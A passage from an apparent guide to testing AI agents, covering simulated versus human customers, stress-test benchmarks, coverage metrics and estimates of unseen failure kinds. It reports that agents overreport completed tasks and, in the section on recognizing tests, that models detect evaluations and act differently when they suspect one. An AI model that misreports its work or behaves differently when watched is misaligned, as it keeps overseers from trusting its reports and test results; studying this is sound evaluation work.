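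The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, and the study includes only the 25 for which all runs finished within the computing budget. These may differ from the others in length or difficulty, so the average loss on them may not hold for the whole benchmark. The study also altered only one input at a time, so it would have missed two faults that do harm only together.

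With the same budget, an evaluator could test fewer conditions on more tasks. The 325 runs per model that cover the original and altered versions of 25 tasks would also cover 65 tasks, each in its original version and under four altered conditions. Six changed outcomes would then amount to about 9 percentage points instead of 24. This design would suit a team that has already screened its list of conditions and wants to know how much each remaining one matters.

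## When test users and environments are simpler than real ones

Once the evaluator has chosen her conditions, she has to create them. She can't count on finding a real customer with a closed card when she needs one, so most agent tests use a simulated customer, a copy of the database and a small program that responds in place of the payment service.

### What simulation buys and what it leaves out

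The main advantage of simpler test users and environments is that they save time and money. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench conversations. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would take about 150 hours. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, spent about $0.25 to $0.47 on each simulated conversation in the simpler versions of their test.

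Simulation also makes paired tests practical, because the evaluator can reset the database and give two agents the same customer with the same cracked kettle. A refund to the wrong person loses no real money, so she can safely test how an agent responds to a stranger posing as the buyer. She can also make the payment service time out in exactly one conversation in ten.

A simulation contains only the variables its builders thought of, plus the tendencies of the model that simulates the customer. Nobody chose those tendencies, and the evaluator won't know how they compare with real customers' behavior until she checks.

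### A customer-service test with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran this check on τ-bench. They kept its 165 retail and airline tasks and its scoring program, used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout, and replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Each person read a task description, played the customer and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could measure how much people differ. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

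To compare behaviour, they counted simple features of the customers' messages, such as the share with three words or fewer. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

Identical values give an overlap of 100. A simulator that shows a feature twice or half as often as people do gets 67. Very short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, an overlap of about 7. The researchers averaged these overlaps into four scores, covering style, how much information the customer gives at once, hedging and questions, and reactions to errors.

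The outcome calibration error measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

$$\text{error} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{people}}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the number of all tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates in that group. A rate that is too high on easy tasks can't cancel one that is too low on hard tasks. Chance differences never cancel either, so even two groups of people don't get an error of zero.

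A sixth measure compares the survey ratings that models and people gave the same conversations. The combined index is the simple average of the six measures, after converting the outcome error to a score out of 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Hedging and questions | Reactions | Ratings | Outcome error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
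| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0 on the index against 92.7 for people. About two thirds of that gap comes from style and ratings, and only about 4% from outcomes. An evaluator who wants to estimate a success rate should therefore look at the outcome error before the index. GPT-4o's outcome error is nearly as low as that of another group of people, although GPT-5.1 has the higher index. Fidelity rose reliably with general ability only in the GPT family, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

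The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated customers being too cooperative and giving too much information at the start. In one task, GPT-4o, playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier, answered in full sentences, said it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. A person with the same task typed only a name and a zip code, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns.

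The 14-point difference is the largest among the 31 simulators, so the typical difference is smaller. Some of it may also come from people who played their part badly. Seshadri and colleagues, who ran a similar study, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. The user was to blame for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Paid participants can misread the task description, whereas real customers usually know what they want. A simulator also isn't realistic just because the agent succeeds less often with it. The agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate users than with people, apparently because those models couldn't follow the role instructions.

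Simulated users are also unreliable judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these disagreements may come from known errors in τ-bench tasks, but people can also be wrong. For example, a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

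A better prompt may not be enough to fix a simulator. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the outcome error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Which customers a simulator resembles

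"People" is too broad a test condition. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer, then picked three at each success level from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design.

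With American participants it was 45.2%, which is close overall, but the average gap within a difficulty level was 15 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 31% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39% of them. Chance probably explains part of the first difference, since an agent can fail a task five times by bad luck and then do better. Chance is less likely to explain the second, because the average for all retail tasks was about 68%, so chance on a second try should have raised the rate on the 60% tasks, if anything.

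The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference in success between the two groups was almost 19 points, although one group had only 22 people of that age. The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

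The choice of simulator also matters when all the customers are simulated. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who updates the simulated customer and the agent at the same time could mistake the effect of the new customer for an improvement in the agent.

### When the agent has to ask colleagues

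Most test environments also give the agent direct access to every tool and record. In a real company, the refund agent might have to ask the warehouse whether a parcel came back and ask the payments team to release the money.

Hsu and Lu ran the same 18 retail tasks from τ-bench in three settings, with the same standard for success. In the first, the agent had all the tools. In the second, a single simulated colleague had them. In the third, six colleagues each had some of the tools and some of the knowledge, and the agent had to find out who could do what. Averaged over four OpenAI models, the success rate fell from 83% in the first setting to 74% in the second and 45% in the third.

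At the last step, GPT-5.2's score fell by 63 points and GPT-5.4's by 30. The two newer models each fell by 11 points, which could be chance with only 18 tasks. In the two easier settings the test could not distinguish any of the models, but with six colleagues it distinguished five of the six pairs. Hsu and Lu made this comparison after seeing the data, but it suggests that a simple environment can hide differences that would matter to a buyer.

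This environment may be harder than a real office. The simulated colleagues never say whom else to ask, though most real ones would. A language model plays them, and its mistakes count against the agent. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent had approached the right colleague but never obtained the information it needed. The logs don't show whether it asked badly or got a bad answer.

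### Websites, phones and tools that misbehave

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks for *StressWeb* and ran every task in seven settings with the same instructions. A program checked several milestones for each task, such as reaching the right page, so the scores are the share of milestones passed, not of tasks completed.

| Setting | What changes | Average for eight models |
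|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 54.3% |
| Noisy code | hidden and decoy elements in the page | 49.8% |
| Failed actions | clicks and typing sometimes have no effect | 46.1% |
| Distorted layout | elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| New click rule, announced | some buttons require a double click | 31.3% |
| New click rule, unannounced | the same, without a notice | 26.2% |

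(The models' separate clean scores average 53.9%, slightly below the stated 54.3%.)

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every setting, so the altered tasks were still possible. They needed 7 to 10 steps on average, while the models needed about 50 to 80 even on the clean sites. Each run stopped after 100 steps. Under the unannounced click rule the models averaged 82 to 98 steps, so many runs must have reached the limit, and a higher limit might have reduced the drop. The models were also bad at noticing failure. Under the new click rules, they reported completing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

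*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added 24 kinds of disturbance to 116 phone tasks. Some changed what the agent saw, such as the font size or screen orientation, some inserted unexpected screens, such as advertisements, and some delayed or dropped the agent's taps. Eight open models lost 13 to 36 points. Each task had only one disturbance, so comparing kinds of disturbance partly means comparing different tasks.

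Agents failed in a few ways. They kept tapping where a button used to be, or carried on as if a tap had worked when it had not registered. Some treated an advertisement as part of the task, while others correctly closed it but then lost track of the task.

*AgentRobustBench*, the source of the failed-call levels in the refund agent's list, covers faults in tool use. Zhou and colleagues applied its 22 conditions to 199 requests and tested 21 models, nearly all small and open. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Failed calls lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered it by about 40. Larger models weren't consistently better at handling failed calls or misleading information. In almost half of one 3-billion-parameter model's failures after a failed call, the model didn't try again and only wrote a message,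 often suggesting that the user try later.

The disturbances in these tests were chosen in advance. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from the assumptions of a successful agent. Its pipeline examines runs in which GPT-5.5 solved a command-line task, identifies an unstated assumption, such as that a certain folder is writable, and changes the environment to make that assumption false. It keeps the new version only if the old solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 can solve the altered task at least once.

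Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. Their average success rates in the three collections were 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points lower on the altered tasks. Some rankings also changed. In the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks, 94.5% to 92.7%, but lost on the altered ones, 61.9% to 74.7%. When the researchers added a notice of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the loss on average. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% and Grok in only 47%. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because the researchers discarded tasks that GPT-5.5 could not solve.

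### Weighting a drop by how often its cause occurs

A disturbance in a test may be rarer or stranger than anything the agent will meet in use. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so a large drop in performance was almost certain. A language model judged whether each change was plausible, but a plausible change can still be rare. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every sample testing tool failures, because they wanted to measure the effect of a failure and not its frequency.

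To estimate how much a drop matters in real use, the evaluator has to multiply it by how often its cause occurs, as in the omitted-variable formula. If 2% of real first calls fail, a 30-point drop lowers the overall score by 0.6 points. Weighting by frequency can also reverse the order of importance. If half of all websites have noisy code and one in 500 has an unexpected double-click rule, then using StressWeb's averages, the noise would lower the score by $0.5 \times 4.5 = 2.25$ points and the click rule by $0.002 \times 28.1 = 0.06$, although the click rule caused the largest drop in the test.

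This is a good reason not to read the benchmark averages as forecasts, but the tests are still useful because the frequency of a condition can change, sometimes for everyone at once. If the payment service renames a field, every refund request after that runs into the new name until someone repairs the agent. A yearly average would make this problem look rare.

Unusual disturbances may also reveal mistakes that an agent makes under normal conditions. Liu, Da and colleagues gave one phone agent an extra step to check for the errors they had found. Its failures fell from 60 to 50 on the disturbed tasks and from 44 to 35 on the clean ones. The extra step may have helped partly by giving the model more time to think, but the agent was evidently making correctable mistakes on the clean tasks too.

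### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent may infer from a tidy database or an implausible customer that it is in a test. The strength of such clues is another situational variable, and an awkward one because it tends to differ between testing and use. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the score is biased.

Models recognize tests fairly often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The paper also reports UK AI Security Institute results showing that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests much more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often unprompted.

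An evaluator therefore can't rely on searching the log for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from real conversations moderately well. At least 94% of the models' answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the signal barely predicted which answers expressed it. But the test prompts also differed from the real conversations in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

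The effect on behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model suspected a test in half of all test episodes but never in real use, the test would understate the unsafe rate by 7.5 points. But the episodes in which it mentioned a test may have differed in other ways, and in one of them the model concluded that it was in a test and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. This evidence is about safety, so it doesn't show whether a refund agent would process refunds better when it suspects a test.

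Tests built from real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in conventional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The method needs no simulated user, but it covers only one reply per conversation and still has to imitate any tools the model calls.

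### Validating a simulator on real conversations

Suppose the shop has run a small pilot with real customers and wants to know whether it can use simulated ones from now on. The evaluator first decides what she needs the simulator for and how large an error she can accept, for example 5 points in the success rate. She then picks real conversations at random and splits them into two sets. She uses one to improve the simulator and keeps the other for the final check, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend.

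For each conversation in the second set, she rebuilds the case with the same order, request and state of the payment service. A colleague checks that the simulated customer's instructions contain what the real customer knew and nothing else. This step is easy to get wrong. After their first runs, Hsu and Lu found that 8 of their 18 customer descriptions didn't match the original tasks, and they had to repeat 384 conversations.

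The evaluator runs the same version of the agent on the rebuilt cases. A clerk then grades the real and simulated conversations by the same rules, without knowing which are which. Some pairs will differ by chance, as in the screening pilot. With 200 cases and a success rate of about 80%, the margin of error for the difference in success rates is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 490 cases.

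She compares success overall and at each level of the important variables, such as with and without an order number. To see how much difference to expect from chance, she splits the real conversations in half and compares the halves in the same way. Behaviour that could affect a refund matters much more than differences in punctuation, so she also checks, for example, how many customers leave out the order number, how many messages they send and how many give up.

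Evaluators can also check whether the simulated conversations look real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a language-model judge compare one real record with one test record and pick the more realistic. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the test record about half the time. The real records should include some in which the agent misbehaved, so that misbehaviour doesn't give the test away. Evaluators should use more than one judge, because *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found that the rates, and part of the ranking of methods, changed with the judging model.

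If the simulator fails the check, replays can help locate the fault. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one kind of misbehaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They had replayed conversations with an earlier model, so they repeated the test with GPT-5.4's own conversations. Any error that remained had to come from the artificial environment, and most of the largest errors did. The shop can do the same by replaying real customers' messages up to the payment step and using the simulated payment service from there. If the results now differ from the real ones, the simulated payment service needs fixing before the simulated customer.

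When a simulator passes validation, the result covers only the agent and the set of customers it was tested with. Before the shop uses the simulator to choose between two agents, the evaluator should have people try both on a smaller set of easy and hard cases and check that the agent that does better with the simulator also does better with people. She should repeat the validation when the model that plays the customer changes, or when the shop starts to serve customers unlike those in the sample.

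## Checking which conditions the tests covered and which they missed

After a test, the evaluator can compare the log of runs with her list of conditions to see which ones the agent worked under. She can't tell from the log which conditions the list is missing. For that she needs indirect evidence, such as how often new kinds of situation still turn up.

### Counting levels, pairs and triples

Coverage is the share of listed conditions, or of their combinations, that at least one test exercised. To measure it for single levels, the evaluator divides the number of levels that occurred by the number she listed. For pairs and triples, she counts combinations of levels from two or three different variables. The nine-situation table for the refund agent, with four variables at three levels each, gives these results:

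| What she counts | Covered | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Pairs | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| Triples | 36 | 108 | 33% |
| All four together | 9 | 81 | 11% |

There are four ways to choose three of the four variables, and each choice has $3^3 = 27$ combinations of levels, which makes 108 triples. Each situation contains four triples. In this table, the levels of any two variables determine the whole row, so no triple occurs twice, and the nine situations cover $9 \times 4 = 36$ of the 108 triples.

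"Full coverage" therefore means little until the evaluator says what she counted. If the agent fails only when a customer without an order number returns part of a discounted set and has a closed card, these nine situations will not reveal the failure. The table still covers many more pairs than a random selection would. Nine situations picked at random would miss a given pair with probability $(8/9)^9 = 0.35$, so they would cover about 35 of the 54.

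The percentage also depends on the total she divides by. The refund agent's full list has 13 variables with 35 levels. The nine situations vary four of these variables and keep the other nine at one level each, so the same test covers 21 of the 35 levels (60%) and 198 of the 563 pairs (35%). Adding a level to the list lowers coverage even though the test hasn't changed, so high coverage is easier to reach with a short list.

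### Conditions in the setup and conditions the agent met

Alexander and colleagues proposed measuring how well tests cover a robot's possible surroundings, which they call situation coverage. In their main example, a simulated car faces 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user, such as trucks and bicycles. Counting the shapes and road users separately gives 19 conditions to cover, while counting every road user at every shape gives 60.

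An evaluator can mark these conditions as covered before the run, by checking that the map contains a T-junction and a truck, or during the run, when the car meets a truck at a T-junction. Alexander and colleagues consider checking during the run more powerful. Full coverage is also harder to reach this way, because the evaluator has to predict what the car will do in order to arrange a particular encounter.

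The refund test has the same problem. Suppose that in situation 7, where the order number is wrong and the original card is closed, the agent hands the case to a clerk before it tries the payment. The agent then never encounters the closed card, even though it was in the setup. The number of covered pairs drops from 54 to 51, because the closed card no longer occurs with a wrong order number, with English or with items from several orders. Coverage of single levels stays at 100%, because the agent encounters closed cards in two other situations.

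In *WM-Cov* (2026), Cui, Wu and colleagues also check whether what happened in a run is valid evidence. They requested 360 simulated driving runs under various weather and traffic conditions, and 304 ran in full. In one group of 15, the driving software never responded, so those runs gave no evidence about its driving. In a separate set of 1,219 simulated events that looked dangerous, 690 were simulation faults, such as emergency stops where the roads on the map did not connect.

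Choosing tests for coverage alone can fill a test set with simulation faults. When Cui and colleagues picked 100 events that way, 58 were invalid and 17 were real driving failures. Their own method picked 99 real failures and no invalid events, with almost the same coverage. The comparison favours their method, which penalized events already marked as likely simulation faults, but the problem is real. A refund evaluator should likewise not count a payment time-out if her own test database had crashed.

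Even a valid tick covers a whole box only if the agent behaves the same way in every situation the box contains, an assumption called the uniformity hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues describe a car that doesn't allow for the length of trucks. It may get into trouble when it arrives from the east while a truck turns in from the north, but be fine when the two vehicles come from other directions. All 60 boxes can be ticked without testing that combination. Alexander and colleagues suggest running each box several times with different details, and say that whoever draws the boxes needs a reason for where the boundaries go, such as what has caused trouble for similar systems.

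The evaluator can use her own results to check whether the tasks in a box are equally hard. Suppose the box "no order number" contains 40 different tasks, she runs each ten times, and the agent succeeds 55% of the time overall. If the tasks were equally hard, the number of successes per task would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 1.6$. If she finds a standard deviation of 3 instead, the probability of success must vary between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. She should then look for the variable that separates the easy tasks from the hard ones, and split the box by that variable.

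### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers have evaluated situation coverage by planting faults in a program and comparing tests designed for coverage with randomly generated tests.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, used a simple simulated car that had to find a target in a road network. They described each map by the distance from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Dividing each distance into six levels gave $6^3 = 216$ boxes. Their coverage-guided generator made 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell in a box that was still empty. A random generator ran every map it made, for the same computing time. Both generators ran each of these maps seven times, once for each planted fault, such as halving the distance at which the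 car could see road markings.

Over five repetitions, the guided generator filled about 80% of the boxes on average, and the random one 36%. Both found all seven planted faults. Guided maps revealed an average of 5.05 faults each, and random maps 4.50. More than half of that small difference came from two faults that matter only when the car overtakes. The car overtakes more on long journeys, and the guided maps had longer journeys. The random generator also got through 218 maps in the time the guided one took for about 170, so it detected faults more often in total, about 980 times against 860.

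This experiment could show little advantage from better coverage. Hawkins and Alexander planted 20 faults but used seven that were easy to trigger, because the car had accidents in about a third of its runs even without a planted fault. Random testing found all seven, so better coverage could not find more. Some of the detections were probably accidents that the car would have had anyway.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, therefore tried faults that should be harder to find. They used CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, and a generator that Tahir and Alexander had built the year before. The generator sets up weather and traffic at a T-junction, favouring the levels of each that it has used least. Random generation had done better than this generator in Tahir and Alexander's own experiment, perhaps because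 their three faults were crude. For example, the car normally recognizes another car when its image software's confidence is at least 70%. Tahir and Alexander raised that threshold to 95%, while Proma and Alexander raised it only to 80%. Random generation again did at least as well as the generator.

However, Proma and Alexander counted failures, and a generator can produce many failures by repeating one bad situation. A generator that spreads its runs over many situations, including easy ones, will score worse even if it finds as many different faults. The guided runs had fewer failures with one of the planted faults than with no fault, so chance variation was probably as large as some of the effects.

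These results are a good reason not to expect coverage-guided generation to beat random generation on simple software with many faults. They don't show whether it would do so on a mature agent whose remaining faults need rare combinations of conditions, because nobody planted such faults. Both studies also used coverage to generate tests. Alexander and colleagues thought coverage might be most valuable for checking tests made another way, which neither study tried.

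### Coverage of the agent's own code

Programmers more often measure coverage as the share of a program's lines that at least one test ran. They also count branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. In an agent, this code belongs to the scaffold, which many developers call the harness.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the code coverage of the tests that come with ten popular open-source agents. They looked especially at code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that checks a proposed tool call. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code and 41% of its branches. The tests mostly use scripted replies in place of a model, so these figures describe the developers' routine checks and don't show how much of the code a benchmark like τ-bench would run.

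A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. Xiong and colleagues also made small deliberate changes to the code and counted how many caused a test to fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of the changes. About another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the change. The tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, ran 93% of the lines but caught only 71% of the changes.

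Coverage was worst where conditions are hard to set up. In a sample of 700 decisions, the tests had tried every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool calls, but for only 18% of those that recover from errors. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator and used it to test the locations of 250 past faults. It detected 43 of them, while the best general-purpose generators detected two. They had selected faults that the existing tests could not expose, so this sample can't be used to estimate what share of all faults escapes testing. In recent versions of the agents, the new generator found 88 unreported faults, including one that left secret access keys in a saved log.

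Code that no test has run can reveal a condition missing from the evaluator's list. If the refund scaffold has a branch for a payment service that reports a partial refund, and no test has reached it, some developer must have thought of that condition, and the evaluator should add it to her list. She can go through the unrun branches with a developer and ask what a customer or a tool would have to do to reach each one. Code coverage would not have led anyone to test the courier robot in snow, though, because its software had no lines about snow.

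### Generating and auditing tests for agents

Evaluators can use language models to find gaps in coverage and write tests to fill them. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, present AgentEval, a system that needs only the agent's chat window. A model first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with the agent. AgentEval then labels each reply with what the agent was doing, such as asking for confirmation, and draws a graph of which activity followed which. It goes through the activities and writes tests that disrupt them, for instance by asking the agent to change an order before it has looked the order up.

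Lin and colleagues tried AgentEval on four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-Bench. They had listed 145 things the agents should be able to do. The tests of ordinary requests covered from 72% of these for the banking agent to 95% for the airline and retail agents. Another 50 tests per agent probed checks and limits, and covered 39 to 46 different ones on average. Nobody has a complete list of the checks and limits, so the evaluator can't express this count as a percentage.

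The tests found faults that would matter to the refund shop. In one test, a customer asked to cancel a $360 order and changed her mind when the agent asked for confirmation, but the agent had already cancelled it. Lin and colleagues checked by hand all 150 runs in which both the automatic judge and a second model with access to the agent's code had reported a fault, and confirmed 86, so an evaluator using such a system should plan to read the reported failures herself. AgentEval can also miss any part of the service that none of its exploratory conversations reached.

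In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) audit existing sets of safety tests. For each test in a set, a model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour, and the researchers keep a small selection that covers the whole set. They add these rules to the agent's instructions and run hundreds of newly generated tests. If the agent still does something unsafe, they conclude that the old set did not cover that case. For example, one agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, suspicious email.

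GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, still acted unsafely in 13% to 78% of the new tests, depending on the benchmark and the kind of task. This rate depends on the agent as well as on the old tests. For email tasks in one benchmark, it was 56% with GPT-4o-mini and 10% with GPT-5, which was better at applying the rules to new cases. The rate is therefore useful for comparing test sets on the same agent, but it doesn't measure how complete a test set is.

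Chen and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe cases rose and then levelled off as they ran more of the generated tests. They do not claim that the tests covered every situation, and the levelling off is weak evidence of full coverage. The generator may have stopped producing new kinds of tests while some situations remained untested.

### Estimating how much is missing

Comparing two independently written lists of conditions can help estimate how many conditions both lists missed. Suppose a designer lists 20 conditions that matter, a tester lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The tester found half of the designer's conditions. If she also found half of all the conditions that matter, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so five are missing from both. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers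 use it to estimate how many faults inspectors have missed. If the designer and the tester tend to think of the same conditions, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the calculation will underestimate how many conditions are missing.

Another method estimates how often the agent will meet a kind of situation that nobody has seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The evaluator draws $N$ episodes at random from real use, sorts them into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are $n_1$ of them, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode will be of an unseen kind is

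$$\hat U = \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

With 24 such kinds in 400 episodes, $\hat U = 24/400 = 6\%$.

This works because the kind of a randomly chosen episode is absent from the other 399 only if it occurred once, which is true of 24 of the 400 episodes. An episode that follows 399 others is therefore of a new kind about 6% of the time, and one that follows 400 is of a new kind almost as often. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most $1/N$, or 0.25 percentage points here.

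A single sample can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the frequencies of the kinds. For 400 episodes and 95% confidence it allows an error of about 26 points, which is too wide to be useful. The usual large-sample approximation for the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n_1(1 - n_1/N) + 2n_2}}{N},$$

where $n_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If ten kinds occurred twice, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the share of unseen kinds is probably between 3% and 9%.

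The method assumes that the episodes are independent random draws from use, and that use stays the same afterwards. An evaluator can't apply it to test cases she chose herself, or use a sample from March to estimate what will be new at Christmas. She also has to decide which episodes are of the same kind. The estimate will be 100% if she distinguishes every product and phrasing, because each episode will be unique, and zero if she calls everything a refund request. She should define the kinds before she looks at the sample, using distinctions that could plausibly affect the agent. She can't define a kind by a condition that the records don't show, such as a clerk refunding the same order.

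If unseen kinds make up 6% of episodes in use, that limits how wrong a test score can be. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of episodes of the kinds already seen, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs in use. Its overall success rate is then between $0.94 \times 0.90 = 84.6\%$, if it always fails in the unseen kinds, and $84.6\% + 6\% = 90.6\%$, if it always succeeds in them.

### From animal species to agent failures

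Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought the method to software testing by treating faults as species that a tester has yet to discover. It applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that fuzzing results describe the generator's inputs, not what users do. It instead samples the faults that users of a trial version run into, so a fault on the sign-in screen counts for more than ten faults in an obscure menu.

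They recommend using the share of faults seen once as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered fault. It is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and a sample of 50, the estimate fell below the true value in 43% of samples, so a developer who treated it as a safe limit would have been too optimistic in those cases. The estimate is also zero whenever no fault occurs exactly once, even though undiscovered faults may remain. Finally, it applies only to the version tested. If the refund agent fails at the order lookup for many customers, those runs don't reach the payment step, and repairing the lookup may expose new faults there.

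In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI agents. They count only new kinds of failure and let the developer define "new". For example, the developer might call a failure new if none of the repairs made so far would have prevented it.

Developers usually check the results repeatedly and stop testing once the results are good enough. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because each check is another opportunity to get a low value by chance. Li and colleagues' bound remains valid however often the developer checks. It uses an imaginary bet, for each possible value $u$ of the remaining risk, that new kinds of failure are rarer than $u$. A session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda u$, and a session with one multiplies it by $1 - \lambda(1-u)$, where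 $\lambda$ is the share of the stake at risk. If the true risk is $u$ or more, the bet doesn't gain on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The developer can therefore rule out $u$ once the stake has grown twentyfold.

If she bets the whole stake and then sees 300 sessions without a new kind of failure, the stake grows by a factor of $(1+u)^{300}$, which reaches 20 at about $u = 1\%$. In practice, new kinds of failure are common at first and would wipe out a bet placed at the start. The method therefore divides the stake among bets that start at different times, and needs more sessions than this simple case. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions, its upper bounds were lower than those from a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. Li and colleagues also extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way,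 and to cases where an imperfect automatic judge labels some of the failures.

A related formula estimates how many new kinds a larger sample would contain. For a sample twice as large, it takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times and so on, giving later terms smaller and smaller weights. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses it to estimate how many theorems a language model has learned that have not yet appeared in its output, by extrapolating to a sample about 100 times larger. A shop could use the formula to judge whether reading another 400 conversations is worthwhile.

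### When no run fails

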